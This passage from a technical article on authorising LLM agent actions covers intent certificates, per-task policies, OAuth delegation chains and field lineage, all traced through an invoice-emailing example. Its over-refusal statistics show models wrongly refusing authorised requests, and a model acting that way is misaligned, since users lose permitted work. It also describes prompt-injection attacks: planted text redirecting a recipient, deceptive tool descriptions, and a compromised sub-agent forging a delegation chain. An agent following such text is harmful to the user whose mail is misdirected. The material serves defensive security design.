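Consistent(C, t, x, ê) = Class(t) ⊆ I⁺ and Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅ and B_R(x) and B_E(ê)

A call passes the check only if every class of its tool is in the allowed set I⁺ and none is in the denied set I⁻, its arguments fall within the resource bounds tested by B_R, and its estimated effect falls within the effect bounds tested by B_E. With this check added, the gateway accepted none of the unsafe calls in the pilot.

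A call then has one of six outcomes:

- **Deny:** the gateway refuses the call.
- **Clarify:** it asks the user a question and creates nothing.
- **Draft:** it saves the proposed action for review.
- **Preflight:** it works out the action's impact in advance and ties the result to these exact arguments.
- **Confirm:** it asks for explicit approval.
- **Execute:** it carries out the action.

If a call fails the consistency check, or its certificate is missing or expired, the gateway must deny the call or ask a clarifying question, since neither response gives the agent any authority. A draft, a preflight or a request for confirmation could still lead to the action, so the gateway may choose these only for a call that has passed the check. A low-confidence certificate also leads to a question, and a medium-confidence one leads to a draft or preflight. Only a low-risk call with a high-confidence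 certificate can execute immediately.

### Why narrowing is not enough

The design's central rule is that a session's policy may only narrow the static policy. Zhu and Wang write this as P_session ⪯ P_static, where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If Maria's employer forbids emailing invoices outside the company, no interpretation of her sentence can lift that ban. The rule holds even if an attacker controls the model that interprets requests, because the gateway applies the static policy separately to every call.

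But the rule does not confine the assistant to what Maria asked for. Let S be the set of calls that static policy permits, C the set that the certificate permits, and R the set that Maria's request justifies. The gateway accepts only calls in both S and C, so

S ∩ C ⊆ S

is true whatever the certificate contains. Maria needs a different guarantee:

S ∩ C ⊆ R

Suppose a model turns her sentence into a certificate for "send email" and leaves out the recipient. The certificate satisfies the rule because it is narrower than the static policy, which also permits deleting and archiving. But it still permits an email to any address, including billing@northwind-pay.example.

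Confinement needs two further conditions. The certificate must be faithful, permitting nothing outside the request (C ⊆ R), and the estimate of effects must be sound, so that the real effect never exceeds it (e_real ≤ ê). If Maria's mail tool copies every outgoing message to a sales database, a call with one recipient produces an email with two, and a check on the call's arguments won't reveal the extra recipient. Zhu and Wang's proof of confinement assumes both conditions and a gateway that every call must pass through.

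Faithfulness is hard to establish in use because it requires an independent statement of R. Researchers can write one for each test task, but for a live request only Maria can say what R is. Zhu and Wang also define "authorised intent" as the part of the system's interpretation that static policy permits. By that definition, a wrong guess about Omar's address would count as authorised if company rules allowed mail to that address. A developer who adopts the design should therefore also require Maria's approval for any inference that affects who receives what.

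### How well the certificates worked

Zhu and Wang first tested enforcement without a language model. They generated 176 synthetic tasks from templates, 102 harmless and 74 involving an attack or an ambiguous request, and wrote the correct certificates themselves. They counted a failure if an unjustified high-risk tool stayed visible or the gateway accepted a call that didn't fit the request. The failure rate was 100% with static policy alone and zero with certificates. No unsafe action ran to completion in either condition, because the underlying system already turned risky writes into drafts. The test shows that the gateway enforces correct limits, but not whether a model will produce them.

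For that, they ran 34 tasks three times with each of three models, giving 306 end-to-end trials, of which 108 were harmless and 198 included an attack or ambiguity. The models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls.

| Model | Unsafe drafts accepted | Unsafe actions completed | Harmless tasks completed without review | Harmless tasks that reached a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 of 66 (0.2424) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
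| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 66 (0.0909) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 18 of 66 (0.2727) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

The absence of completed unsafe actions is weak evidence that the certificates work, because the system also completed no harmless tasks without review, and the study had no matching run with the certificates switched off. An unsafe draft does no immediate damage, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may fool them. For example, a careless reviewer could approve a draft addressed to the wrong Omar with one click.

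Most harmless trials failed because the model produced a malformed call, which happened in 67 of the 108. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the model proposed a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate's bounds were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a deceptive tool description led the model to a "create" action that looked legitimate. In a smaller set of tasks modelled on other benchmarks, all six trials with injected instructions ended in a question or a blocked call.

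The models were much better at recognising the kind of request than its details. In a separate test of 55 requests, they identified the intent class 73% to 85% of the time but the exact resources only 18% to 58%. In Maria's case, a model might recognise that she wants to send an email but fail to identify the recipient. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well do better.

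Zhu and Wang also tried a normaliser, a program that converts the models' varied field names into standard ones and applies stricter bounds. They re-scored the saved trials instead of running new ones. Strict checks on the bounds cut the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15, and a stricter gate cut them to zero. Harmless tasks that reached a draft fell from 36 to 15. They wrote the normaliser's rules after studying these same failures, so it may work less well on new tasks.

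### Policies that a model writes for each task

Nobody can write limits by hand for every request an assistant might receive, so several research systems have a model write them. Surapani and colleagues point out that if the model being controlled writes its own policy, an attacker who manipulates the prompt could use the authorisation process to gain authority.

One answer is to restrict what the policy-writing model reads. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a separate model receives the user's request and trusted context, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of messages. The model writes conditions for each tool, giving a reason for each condition, and ordinary code enforces them. The developer has to choose the trusted context carefully. If Maria's mail program saves everyone who emails her as a contact, a stranger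 could add a second Omar to her contacts by emailing her under that name.

In their example, the user asks for urgent work emails to be answered, and the model permits sending only to recipients that match a pattern for work.com. The printed pattern has no end marker, so it would also match an address at work.com.attacker.example. For a known recipient such as Omar, the software should compare the whole address instead of using a pattern.

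A policy written only from the request can't cover everything. If Maria says "do what Priya asks in her last email", the assistant has to read that email before anyone can tell which tools it needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the work proceeds. For each proposed policy P′, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows. If so, the revision counts as a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If P′ would allow even one new call, the revision counts as an expansion and requires approval. In the paper's tests, only 6% of revisions were expansions.

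The solver prevents the policy from being expanded unnoticed, but the model can still narrow it to the wrong value. If Maria's initial policy allowed sending to any contact, planted text could lead the model to narrow it to a contact she didn't mean, and the solver would accept the change. So when the instruction specifies a recipient, the initial policy has to allow only that recipient.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that moves this job entirely from the agent's side to the online services. Each service uses its own model to derive from the user's task the exact call it should expect, and it can also check values that other services computed. PAuth aims to authorise only the operation the user asked for. The paper notes that a company rule capping payments at $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100. PAuth assumes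 that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. To check Maria's email this way, her mail provider would need to receive her instruction and interpret it with its own model.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, divide the policy into fields and let each source fill only the fields assigned to it. For example, if the recipient field belonged to the user, a tool's description could not fill it. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, present IntentFlow, which compares individual arguments in each call, such as the recipient or attachment, with a list derived from the request. It is meant to catch addresses that come from a trustworthy source but that the user didn't ask for, such as the legal team's address from the company directory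 when the user said "my manager".

| System | Test | Attacks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian | 20 file and email tasks, with one email requesting forwarding | Blocked forwarding except when the task was to carry out urgent emails | Completed 12.0 on average, against 14.0 with no policy and none with a ban on all changes |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Two benchmarks of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and ASB | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed close to the undefended level |
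| PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues | 100 harmless tasks and 634 altered calls | Blocked all 634 | Accepted all 100 |
| IntentFlow, by Ameur and colleagues | 200 attacks and 200 matching harmless tasks | 12.0% succeeded, against 50.5% when the system checked only where values came from | Executed all 200 |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, and some of the figures need qualification. Progent's main results come from runs in which the system approved every expansion automatically, so they reflect the policies the model wrote, not the solver's check. The initial policy, with no later revisions, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies.

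IntentFlow's results depend on correct lists that the researchers supplied. When they repeated the main test with lists extracted by a model, no decision changed, but they caution that the benchmark is not a demanding test of extraction. IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on values such as recipients and attachments. The 24 attacks it failed to block all altered content, including eight email subjects. The system can compare an address with a list, but it has no list of acceptable sentences, so limits on the covering note are weak too.

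Several of these designs also don't enforce Maria's limit of one email. Conseca checks each action separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it would therefore miss an agent that floods inboxes with individually acceptable messages. IntentFlow likewise keeps no state between calls. Zhu and Wang propose that a certificate expire once its effect is complete, which would enforce the limit, but they list this among the features their production version still needs. The gateway has to count the emails itself until a policy language can do so.

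Translating the instruction into a policy is a deeper weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing systems usually leave this step to a model call that nobody validates, so their guarantees hold only if the resulting policy is correct. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a strict verifier that rejects policies mentioning things that don't exist, and a second model that judges whether the policy fits the user's intent. The verifier would catch an invented address but not the address of a real person whom Maria didn't mean. *ActGov* (2026) also has a model draft rules that compile into fixed checks, and it separates permission for a task from permission for a particular argument. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applies a task's policy while the model is generating its output, so the model can, for instance, share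 a document but not make it public.

These ideas are still mostly confined to research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found four papers describing systems that generate or rewrite policies during a task, but no production systems that do so. In the products it reviewed, ordinary users could state their restrictions only in plain language, which the model might not follow. Strict enforcement required a developer's skills or an administrator's privileges.

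### When the instruction is ambiguous

Suppose Maria's contacts contain two accountants named Omar, one at ledger.example and one at tallis.example. A model may well choose one and carry on, and every later check will then confirm that the email went to the chosen address. The software should look for all matching contacts and stop if it finds more than one. It can then prompt Maria to choose between Omar at ledger.example and Omar at tallis.example. Choosing the Omar she wrote to most recently would be reasonable only if she had already agreed to that rule.

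The options should come from her contacts and never from her inbox, because a stranger can email her under the name Omar. Her answer also has to make sense without the question, so each option can be a button that submits a full sentence, such as "Send it to Omar at ledger.example".

A stricter way to prevent wrong guesses is to accept only what the user typed. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) has a model list the files, hosts and addresses that a task names, then discards any that the request's exact wording doesn't support. This stops the model from inventing a target, but people rarely type email addresses. Ameur and colleagues tested a check that required each value to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 attacks but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks, because the user had referred to a person or database by another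 name. IntentFlow handled all 100 correctly using a hand-made directory that maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. Someone has to keep such a directory current, because an out-of-date entry would authorise the wrong person.

"Send it to the team" raises a different problem, because Maria may not know exactly who is on the team's list. If the limit permits team@company.example, the mail system looks up the recipients when it delivers the email, and they may include an outside contractor added since she last checked. The software can replace the list with its current members, show her their names or at least the number of people outside the company, and permit only the current members' addresses. If it can't find out who is on the list, it can't estimate the email's effect, and Zhu and Wang's rules require it to deny the email or ask a question.

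Sometimes the assistant has to read the mail to find out who the recipients are, as when Maria says "reply to everyone who asked for the invoice". The stranger can ask for the invoice too. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. It reports that a rule admitting only targets named by the user blocks little legitimate work for payments and requested bookings, but too much for open-ended messaging, where legitimate tasks often involve people the agent discovers by reading. Allowing previously used targets doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in 2.8% of the protected banking tests an attack still diverted a payment to a payee already in the account's history.

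Splitting such a task into stages gives each stage its own limits. If Maria says, "Find Northwind's unpaid invoices, show them to me and send Omar the ones I pick," the first stage's limits allow searching and reading but not sending. The assistant reads the planted text during this stage, when it cannot act on it. After Maria picks two invoices, the software creates new limits that allow one email to Omar with those two files, identified by their digests. Zhu and Wang recommend the same division for a request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, because a single certificate for the whole job would let the agent delete records while it was still searching.

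Granting permission in stages doesn't always require asking the user another question. Maria specifies the recipient and the kind of file in her original request, before the assistant opens her inbox, so the software can withhold permission to send until it has identified the invoice, then grant that permission without interrupting her.

### Asking for clarification or refusing

Refusing every unclear request is safe but makes the assistant much less useful. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, IntentFlow had to work out which database address a request referred to. It completed 14 of 30 harmless requests (46.7%) when it refused any it couldn't resolve, and 28 (93.3%) when it asked the user about them instead. No attack succeeded under either rule. The experiment assumed that the user always answered correctly, so 93.3% is an upper limit on what asking can achieve.

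When the agent's own model decides whether a request is authorised, it tends to refuse too often. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests in which one is authorised and the other isn't. Given labels showing the source of each piece of text, models handled 91.2% of the unauthorised requests correctly but only 58.0% of the authorised ones. With the full set of authorisation details, the figure for authorised requests fell to 53.8%, and in more of the failures models misread the list of permissions and claimed that an authorisation was missing. A program that compares a call with explicit limits doesn't make that mistake, but it will refuse harmless work if the limits are too tight.

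Asking questions before starting work can improve an agent's results as well as its safety. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared agents on original and clarified versions of the same instructions, and clarification made more tasks reliably solvable than it made unreliable. But an agent that asks often doesn't necessarily ask when it needs to. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, asked questions for 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding for 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Agents using other methods asked about as often but differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed.

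Each question also takes some of Maria's attention. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't check a stream of low-level calls and will eventually turn on automatic approval. An attacker can exploit this by provoking plausible requests until the user stops reading them. Surapani and colleagues suggest reducing this burden with templates, limits that the user approves in advance for a common type of task. Maria could approve one for "send one existing document to one person in my contacts", and the software would ask only when it couldn't identify the document or the person.

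The software should ask the user when choosing between two plausible readings of the instruction would change what information is sent or who receives it, since nobody can reliably recall an email. It doesn't need to ask whether the covering note should begin "Hi" or "Dear". If the Northwind invoice with the latest issue date also arrived last, both meanings of "latest" refer to the same file, so the software doesn't need to ask which one the user meant.

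The software should refuse some proposals without asking the user. If billing@northwind-pay.example appears only in a stranger's message, asking Maria whether to copy it in would pass on the attacker's request in her own assistant's words. The version of IntentFlow that consults the user still blocks injected values found in neither the request nor the limits derived from it. Maria's software can likewise block the address, send the invoice only to Omar, and tell her afterwards that a message in her inbox contained a request to add a recipient.

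## Passing authority from the user to agents and sub-agents

When an agent asks the gateway to send an email, the gateway has to establish whether the agent's authority to do so comes from Maria. She instructed the assistant, but the assistant may pass the work to another agent. The delegation chain is the record of who passed authority to whom, from the user to the agent that acts.

Suppose the assistant gives its sub-agent the whole job of writing to Omar. The sub-agent writes the covering note and passes the email to a third agent, the mail agent, which submits it to the gateway. Authority then passes from one party to another three times.

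| Hop | Permissions | Given | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to the assistant | Search and read mail, look up a contact, send one email to omar@ledger.example with Northwind's latest invoice | 09:14:05 | 10:14:05 |
| Assistant to sub-agent | Read that invoice, send one email to omar@ledger.example with it | 09:16:00 | 09:31:00 |
| Sub-agent to mail agent | Send one email to omar@ledger.example with that invoice | 09:18:00 | 09:23:00 |

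These permissions can be narrowed when they are passed on but never widened, a rule called attenuation. The sub-agent's own task is only to write a note, but it must hold permission to send the email in order to pass that permission on, so it could also send the email itself.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

The published standard for passing OAuth authority along is Token Exchange, RFC 8693, from 2020. The assistant sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the sub-agent, which can later do the same for the mail agent. In the new token, the field (or "claim") called sub still names Maria, while act names the agent now acting for her. Earlier agents can appear nested inside it:

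```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "gateway",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sub-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The nested claim lists the agents in order, but omits what each agent was allowed to do, when it received that authority and what Maria asked for. The gateway can read the final scope but can't detect whether an agent along the way widened it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) points out that the standard also instructs recipients to base decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier agents are listed for audit.

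Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that RFC 8693 permits nesting without defining how servers should build, extend or check the list over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" profiles, the authorisation server attests to the list. In the "verified" profiles, each agent also signs a proof of its own step. Either way, the recipient may see the whole list, a selected part or only the current agent. Hiding the earlier agents protects a company's internal arrangements, but a gateway that must check whether the sub-agent took part can't use a token that conceals this.

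A server's signature on a token doesn't guarantee that the delegation history in it is true. A token exchange request can contain one token for the user's authority and another for the agent. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes a flaw disclosed to the OAuth mailing list on 26 February 2026 that lets a compromised agent submit two tokens from different delegations. The server then issues a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

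### The delegation_chain record

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim to accompany the `act` claim. It holds one record for each time an agent passes authority to another, newest first. The mail agent's record could contain the following.

| Field | Content | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | The sub-agent | Required |
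| delegatee_id | The mail agent | Required |
| delegation_timestamp | 09:18:00 UTC | Required |
| scope | mail.send | Optional |
| delegated_policy | One email to omar@ledger.example with the invoice's digest | Optional |
| operation_summary | "Send the invoice to Omar" | Optional |
| root_evidence_ref | The identifier of Maria's intent record | Required in the first record if the system keeps structured evidence of consent |
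| delegator_signature | The sub-agent's signature | Recommended |
| as_signature | The authorisation server's signature | Required |

Before signing, the server checks that the sub-agent's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than the sub-agent's own, and that the mail agent is genuine and active. It can also pause to ask Maria for approval, which the draft recommends when an agent is new to her, the operation is high-risk or the authority crosses into another organisation. Her approval covers the new agent and its permissions but not the wording of the email.

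Maria's grant to the assistant is the root authorisation, and its token contains no chain. In the draft's worked example, the first of her three hops therefore adds no record, which leaves two. The same arrangement has three records in a passage on attacks, so developers would have to agree on one reading.

Both signatures cover the same fields. The server's signature stops an agent from inventing a record, while the sub-agent's stops the server from doing so and makes it hard for the sub-agent's operator to deny the delegation. But the draft defines no request parameter for sending the sub-agent's signature to the server, so implementations might send it in different ways. Another limitation is that a hijacked sub-agent would sign whatever delegation the planted text led it to make.

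The optional policy field matters more for email than the signatures do. Liu and colleagues expect typical deployments to leave the field out and rely on scopes. Both of Maria's records might then contain mail.send and nothing about Omar, so a change of recipient from one record to the next wouldn't show.

Including a policy makes it necessary to compare two policies. The draft permits general policy languages such as Rego, in which software can't always decide whether one policy is narrower than another. The verifier may then trust that the server compared them. Comparison can go wrong even in the draft's own two-hop example, where one agent receives permission for the action "cart_op" and passes on permission for "inventory_check" on a single item. The second permission looks narrower to a person, but a literal comparison finds an action that the first didn't allow. For email, a list of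 exact addresses and a maximum number of messages would be much easier to compare.

The root_evidence_ref field links the chain to what the user agreed to, but the draft has no step for comparing the first hop's permissions with the user's words. In another of its examples, the user approved "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the assistant then delegated inventory operations as well. Narrowing permissions at later hops can't correct that, so the gateway has to compare the first hop's permissions with the limits derived from Maria's instruction.

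### Tokens that their holders can narrow

The agents in these designs go back to a server at each hop. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a token by itself. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a keyed hash, or HMAC, of the token's identifier. Each holder can add a restriction, called a caveat, and use the previous result as the key for the next hash:

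```
s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "recipient = omar@ledger.example")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 09:23:00 UTC")
```

The mail agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s2. It would need s1 to remove the time limit, and it can't compute s1 from s2. The gateway recomputes the hashes from K and requires every caveat to hold. Adding a caveat can therefore only narrow the permission, and no program has to compare two policies.

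The gateway needs K to do this, and anyone with K can also create new macaroons. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each holder signs any block it adds with a one-time key that came with the token. A service can check the token with the issuer's public key. Neither format records by default which agent added a restriction, so they are better at limiting what the mail agent can do than at showing how it got its authority.

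Asor proposes a similar scheme built from ordinary OAuth tokens. Each token states its permissions in full, and the verifier receives the whole series, from the root token to the last. It requires

A₃ ≤ A₂ ≤ A₁

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the permissions of the assistant, the sub-agent and the mail agent, and ≤ means "no broader than". A later token must repeat every constraint in the earlier one with an equal or tighter value. Leaving out the recipient list counts as widening, because no list would mean no limit. If the verifier meets a type of constraint it doesn't know, it must refuse the action.

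Each later token also contains a digest of the exact bytes of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different parent. The draft requires the root token to verify under a trusted key, but it doesn't specify whose key must sign the later tokens. A developer should require each one to be signed with the key of the agent that held its parent. Otherwise, someone who copied the sub-agent's token could sign a new token beneath it and name their own key as the holder's.

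### Human Delegation Provenance

A chain of permissions doesn't show whether the agents gradually changed the task. If the sub-agent understood "email the invoice to Omar" as "ask Omar to dispute the invoice", every permission in Maria's chain would still be valid. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) addresses this by storing the user's request, preferably in their own words, alongside each agent's summary of its task. An auditor can read these in order and find where the meaning changed.

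An issuer, usually the user's application, signs the request and then every hop:

signatureₙ = Sign(issuer's key, [root signature, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, new hop])

Changing an early hop invalidates every signature after it. An auditor can check the whole record years later with only the issuer's 32-byte public key, but an agent must contact the issuer to add a hop. The agents sign nothing, so the record proves what the issuer was told about the sub-agent, not that the sub-agent agreed to it. Dalugoda plans to add optional agent signatures in a later version.

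HDP doesn't enforce anything. A hop has no field for narrower permissions, and since the October 2026 revision a service must not grant or refuse any action based on an HDP record. Earlier revisions allowed such checks, but Dalugoda removed them after a reviewer argued that a second access control system gives attackers another target. Maria's gateway would therefore need a separate token to decide whether to send the email, and could keep the HDP record for a later investigation.

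| Design | Who signs or seals each hop | What can be checked offline | How narrowing is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested act | The server signs the whole token | The token's signature | It isn't |
| delegation_chain | The server, and optionally the delegating agent | Signatures, continuity and scopes | The server compares scopes, and the verifier checks again |
| HDP | The issuer | The recorded hops, but not whether the last ones are missing | It isn't |
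| Macaroons | The holder extends a keyed hash | Everything, by a verifier with the secret key | Every added restriction must hold |
| Biscuit | The holder, with a one-time key | Everything, with the issuer's public key | Every added restriction must hold |
| Asor's tokens | Unspecified after the root | Everything, with a stored revocation list | The verifier compares each token with its parent |

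### Checking Maria's chain

When the mail agent presents a delegation_chain token, the gateway can check it in this order and refuse at the first failure.

1. Signatures. The gateway verifies the server's signature on the whole token and on each record, then any signatures by the agents.
2. Continuity. The agent that received authority in one record must be the agent that passes it on in the next. The sub-agent does both here. The final recipient must match the act claim and the agent making the request, which proves possession of its key. The gateway also confirms that the assistant, at the start, held a token that Maria granted.
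3. Narrowing. No record may permit more than the one before it. The gateway compares recipients, attachments and message counts as well as scopes.
4. Expiry. The time must be before 09:23:00, and no token may outlast the one it came from.
5. Revocation. Maria's instruction, each delegation and each agent's identity must still be in force.
6. Audience. The aud claim must name this gateway, so that a token issued for the company's calendar can't send mail. Neither the checklist by Liu and colleagues nor Asor's eight steps lists this separately, although both token formats include the claim.
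7. Depth. The chain must not exceed the permitted length. Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five hops, partly because each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes and web servers often limit request headers to about 8 kilobytes.

Dalugoda argues against using depth limits to control authority. An agent that has reached the limit can share its credential or act on another agent's instructions, so the limit hides further delegation without preventing it. The limit still helps keep tokens small and catch runaway delegation, but the gateway shouldn't treat a short chain as evidence that few agents took part.

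### Three faulty chains

Suppose the planted text leads the sub-agent to request a token that lets the mail agent write to billing@northwind-pay.example as well as to Omar. The server should refuse the request. If it doesn't, the gateway's narrowing check rejects the chain because the sub-agent was allowed to write only to Omar. The check works only if the records include recipients, because if they include only scopes, both agents have mail.send and the chain passes.

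If someone deletes the hop in which the assistant passed authority to the sub-agent, the token's signature no longer matches its contents and the first check fails. If a faulty server leaves that hop out before signing, the signature is valid, but the chain starts with the sub-agent. The gateway then rejects it at the continuity check because Maria never granted the sub-agent a root token. However, HDP's signatures don't reveal the deletion of the newest hops, so the sub-agent could remove the mail agent's hop and present the shorter record as complete. No format can expose a hop that nobody recorded, so Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agents' control, such as the gateway, record the hops.

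A hop taken from another session is harder to detect. Suppose Maria has also given the assistant a standing instruction to answer customer mail, and for that task the assistant lets the same sub-agent write to any customer. If the sub-agent is compromised, it can use the record of that broader permission as the parent of the mail agent's permission in the invoice task. The agents' names match, each record has a genuine signature, and the permissions appear to narrow from one hop to the next. The token's signature fails if the sub-agent edits the token itself, but it is valid if the sub-agent deceives the server into issuing the mixed chain.

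With Asor's digest of the parent token, this chain would fail verification, because the mail agent's token would contain the digest of a different parent. Sweeney gets the same result with a signed receipt for each hop that lists both tokens, both agents and the permissions passed on. In a delegation_chain token, the gateway can compare the root_evidence_ref values, which would point to two different instructions. The draft's checklist doesn't include this comparison, and the field is often optional, so a developer would have to require both the field and the comparison.

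### Branches, merges and repeated permissions

The three-hop chain gave the sub-agent permission to send email, which it didn't need. A safer assistant would delegate the two tasks separately, asking the sub-agent to write the note and the mail agent to send the email. The sub-agent would then have no authority to send anything. But the chain presented to the gateway would run from Maria to the assistant to the mail agent, and would not include the agent that wrote the text.

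Liu and colleagues cover only linear chains. They leave "diamond-shaped" delegation, where separate paths meet again at one agent, to future work. Prasad and colleagues represent branches as separate tokens and define no way to merge them. An HDP hop can identify only one earlier hop as its cause. The sub-agent's and mail agent's hops could both point to the assistant's, but a hop can't show that the email combined work from two agents. Agents working at the same time can also extend the same HDP record into two different versions, each with valid signatures, unless the issuer accepts only one extension at a time.

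Permissions also multiply when a delegation chain branches. If the assistant permits two mail agents to send one email each, both chains are valid and Omar may receive two emails. Song (2026) observes that when sub-agents obtain authorisation separately, nothing limits the group's total authority, and proposes that a lead agent request tokens for all of them. That gives the server a view of the whole group, but the gateway still has to count sent emails per instruction rather than per token.

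### Cancelling while agents are at work

Suppose Maria cancels at 09:20, when the mail agent has its token but hasn't yet sent the email. Under the delegation_chain draft, cancelling the root authorisation invalidates every token derived from it. The assistant can also revoke only its delegation to the mail agent, which invalidates that agent's token but lets the assistant continue.

The draft is less clear about how soon the gateway learns of a revocation. It requires a live check that the root authorisation is still valid, but elsewhere it treats short token lifetimes as a sufficient way to detect revocation. A gateway that relied on lifetimes alone would honour the mail agent's token until it expired at 09:23. Asor's offline verifier could also accept a revoked token if its stored revocation list is out of date. Sweeney avoids most of the delay by having a central server hold the credentials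 and carry out every call. That server must invalidate a revoked token within one second and everything derived from it within five.

Offline checking has little value for a gateway, which must be online to send mail. The gateway can find out whether Maria has cancelled by checking her intent record before each send, so it needs offline checks only to avoid trusting the agents' own accounts of the delegation chain. Offline checks are more useful to auditors, because the servers involved may no longer exist by the time of an audit.

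Revocation can also block an email that Maria still wants sent. Under the delegation_chain draft, the whole chain becomes invalid if any agent's identity is revoked or its key expires. Many systems shut down a sub-agent as soon as it finishes its task. If that also revokes the identity of the sub-agent that wrote the note, the gateway will reject the email. The system should keep the identity valid until the mail agent has finished.

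### What a valid chain proves

If every check passes, the results show that the authorisation server recorded each delegation, that the permissions the gateway compared never widened and that the mail agent holds the right key. A signature from each delegating agent adds evidence that doesn't depend on the server alone. None of this shows which model was running. Sweeney notes that an agent's credential remains valid if its operator substitutes a different model.

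The chain also does not show that the agent used its authority as Maria wished. If the assistant had passed on permission to write to anyone in her contacts, the mail agent could send the invoice to Priya with a valid chain. A narrower permission would prevent that mistake, but not an earlier one, such as choosing the wrong Omar, which every agent would pass on. If the email went to the correct Omar but the planted text had changed the covering note, the chain would look the same as if the note were unchanged.

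### Standards in December 2026

The IETF has added agent delegation to the work of its OAuth working group. The group's new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), took effect on 4 June. Its "Complex Delegation" item covers authorisation for automated agents working on behalf of users, including across organisations. The charter doesn't specify a design. The group is to coordinate with WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identity for software services.

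The working group's adopted documents cover related problems. Its identity-chaining specification lets one organisation's server pass a user's identity and authorisation to another's, but doesn't limit what each agent in a chain may do. The specification went through a final round of comments, which the IETF (2026) scheduled to end on 11 May, and Sweeney reports that it has been approved for publication. Transaction Tokens carry fixed details of a request between services within one organisation. They were due to go to the steering group in December 2026, according to the IETF's milestones.

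The proposals for agent chains remain individual drafts.

| Draft | Version | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| delegation_chain, by Liu and colleagues | June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Credential delegation, by Sweeney | July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Attenuated delegation, by Asor | August 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
| HDP, by Dalugoda | October 2026 | 9 April 2027 |

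*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader framework with more support from industry. Engineers from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta helped write it, and WIMSE was discussing its adoption in mid-2026. It describes how to apply existing standards and leaves the mechanics of delegation to OAuth.

Agreement on those mechanics may take a while. At the OAuth group's June meeting, George Fletcher counted seven drafts on delegation mechanics alone and said the group needed something more capable than the sub and act claims. According to the IETF minutes, Pieter Kasselman warned that some infrastructure changes could take nearly a decade. For now, a developer can use the published standards for token exchange and key-bound tokens, but has to choose a format for the delegation chain and make sure that every server and gateway involved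 interprets it the same way.

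## Tracing where the recipient, text and attachments came from

A valid delegation chain doesn't show whether the address on an email came from Maria's contacts or from a stranger's message. To tell these apart, the gateway needs data lineage, a record of where each value in the email came from and what the software did to it.

### The lineage of each field

| Field | Value | Source | What outside mail may contribute |
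|---|---|---|---|
| To | omar@ledger.example | Maria's contacts, under the name in her instruction | Nothing |
| Copy fields | Empty | Maria named nobody else | Nothing |
| Attachment | Northwind's latest invoice | A message from Northwind that the search returned | The file, but not the choice of file |
| Subject | "Northwind invoice" | A fixed phrase in the assistant's software | Nothing |
| Covering note | A few sentences | The sub-agent, which read the invoice | Facts and quotations |

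An email's fields need separate checks because the rules about which sources can influence them differ. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page emailed to boss@company.com. The page has to influence the body but must not influence the recipient. A check on the whole call would either block the task because the page influenced it, or allow that influence and let text on the page change the recipient.

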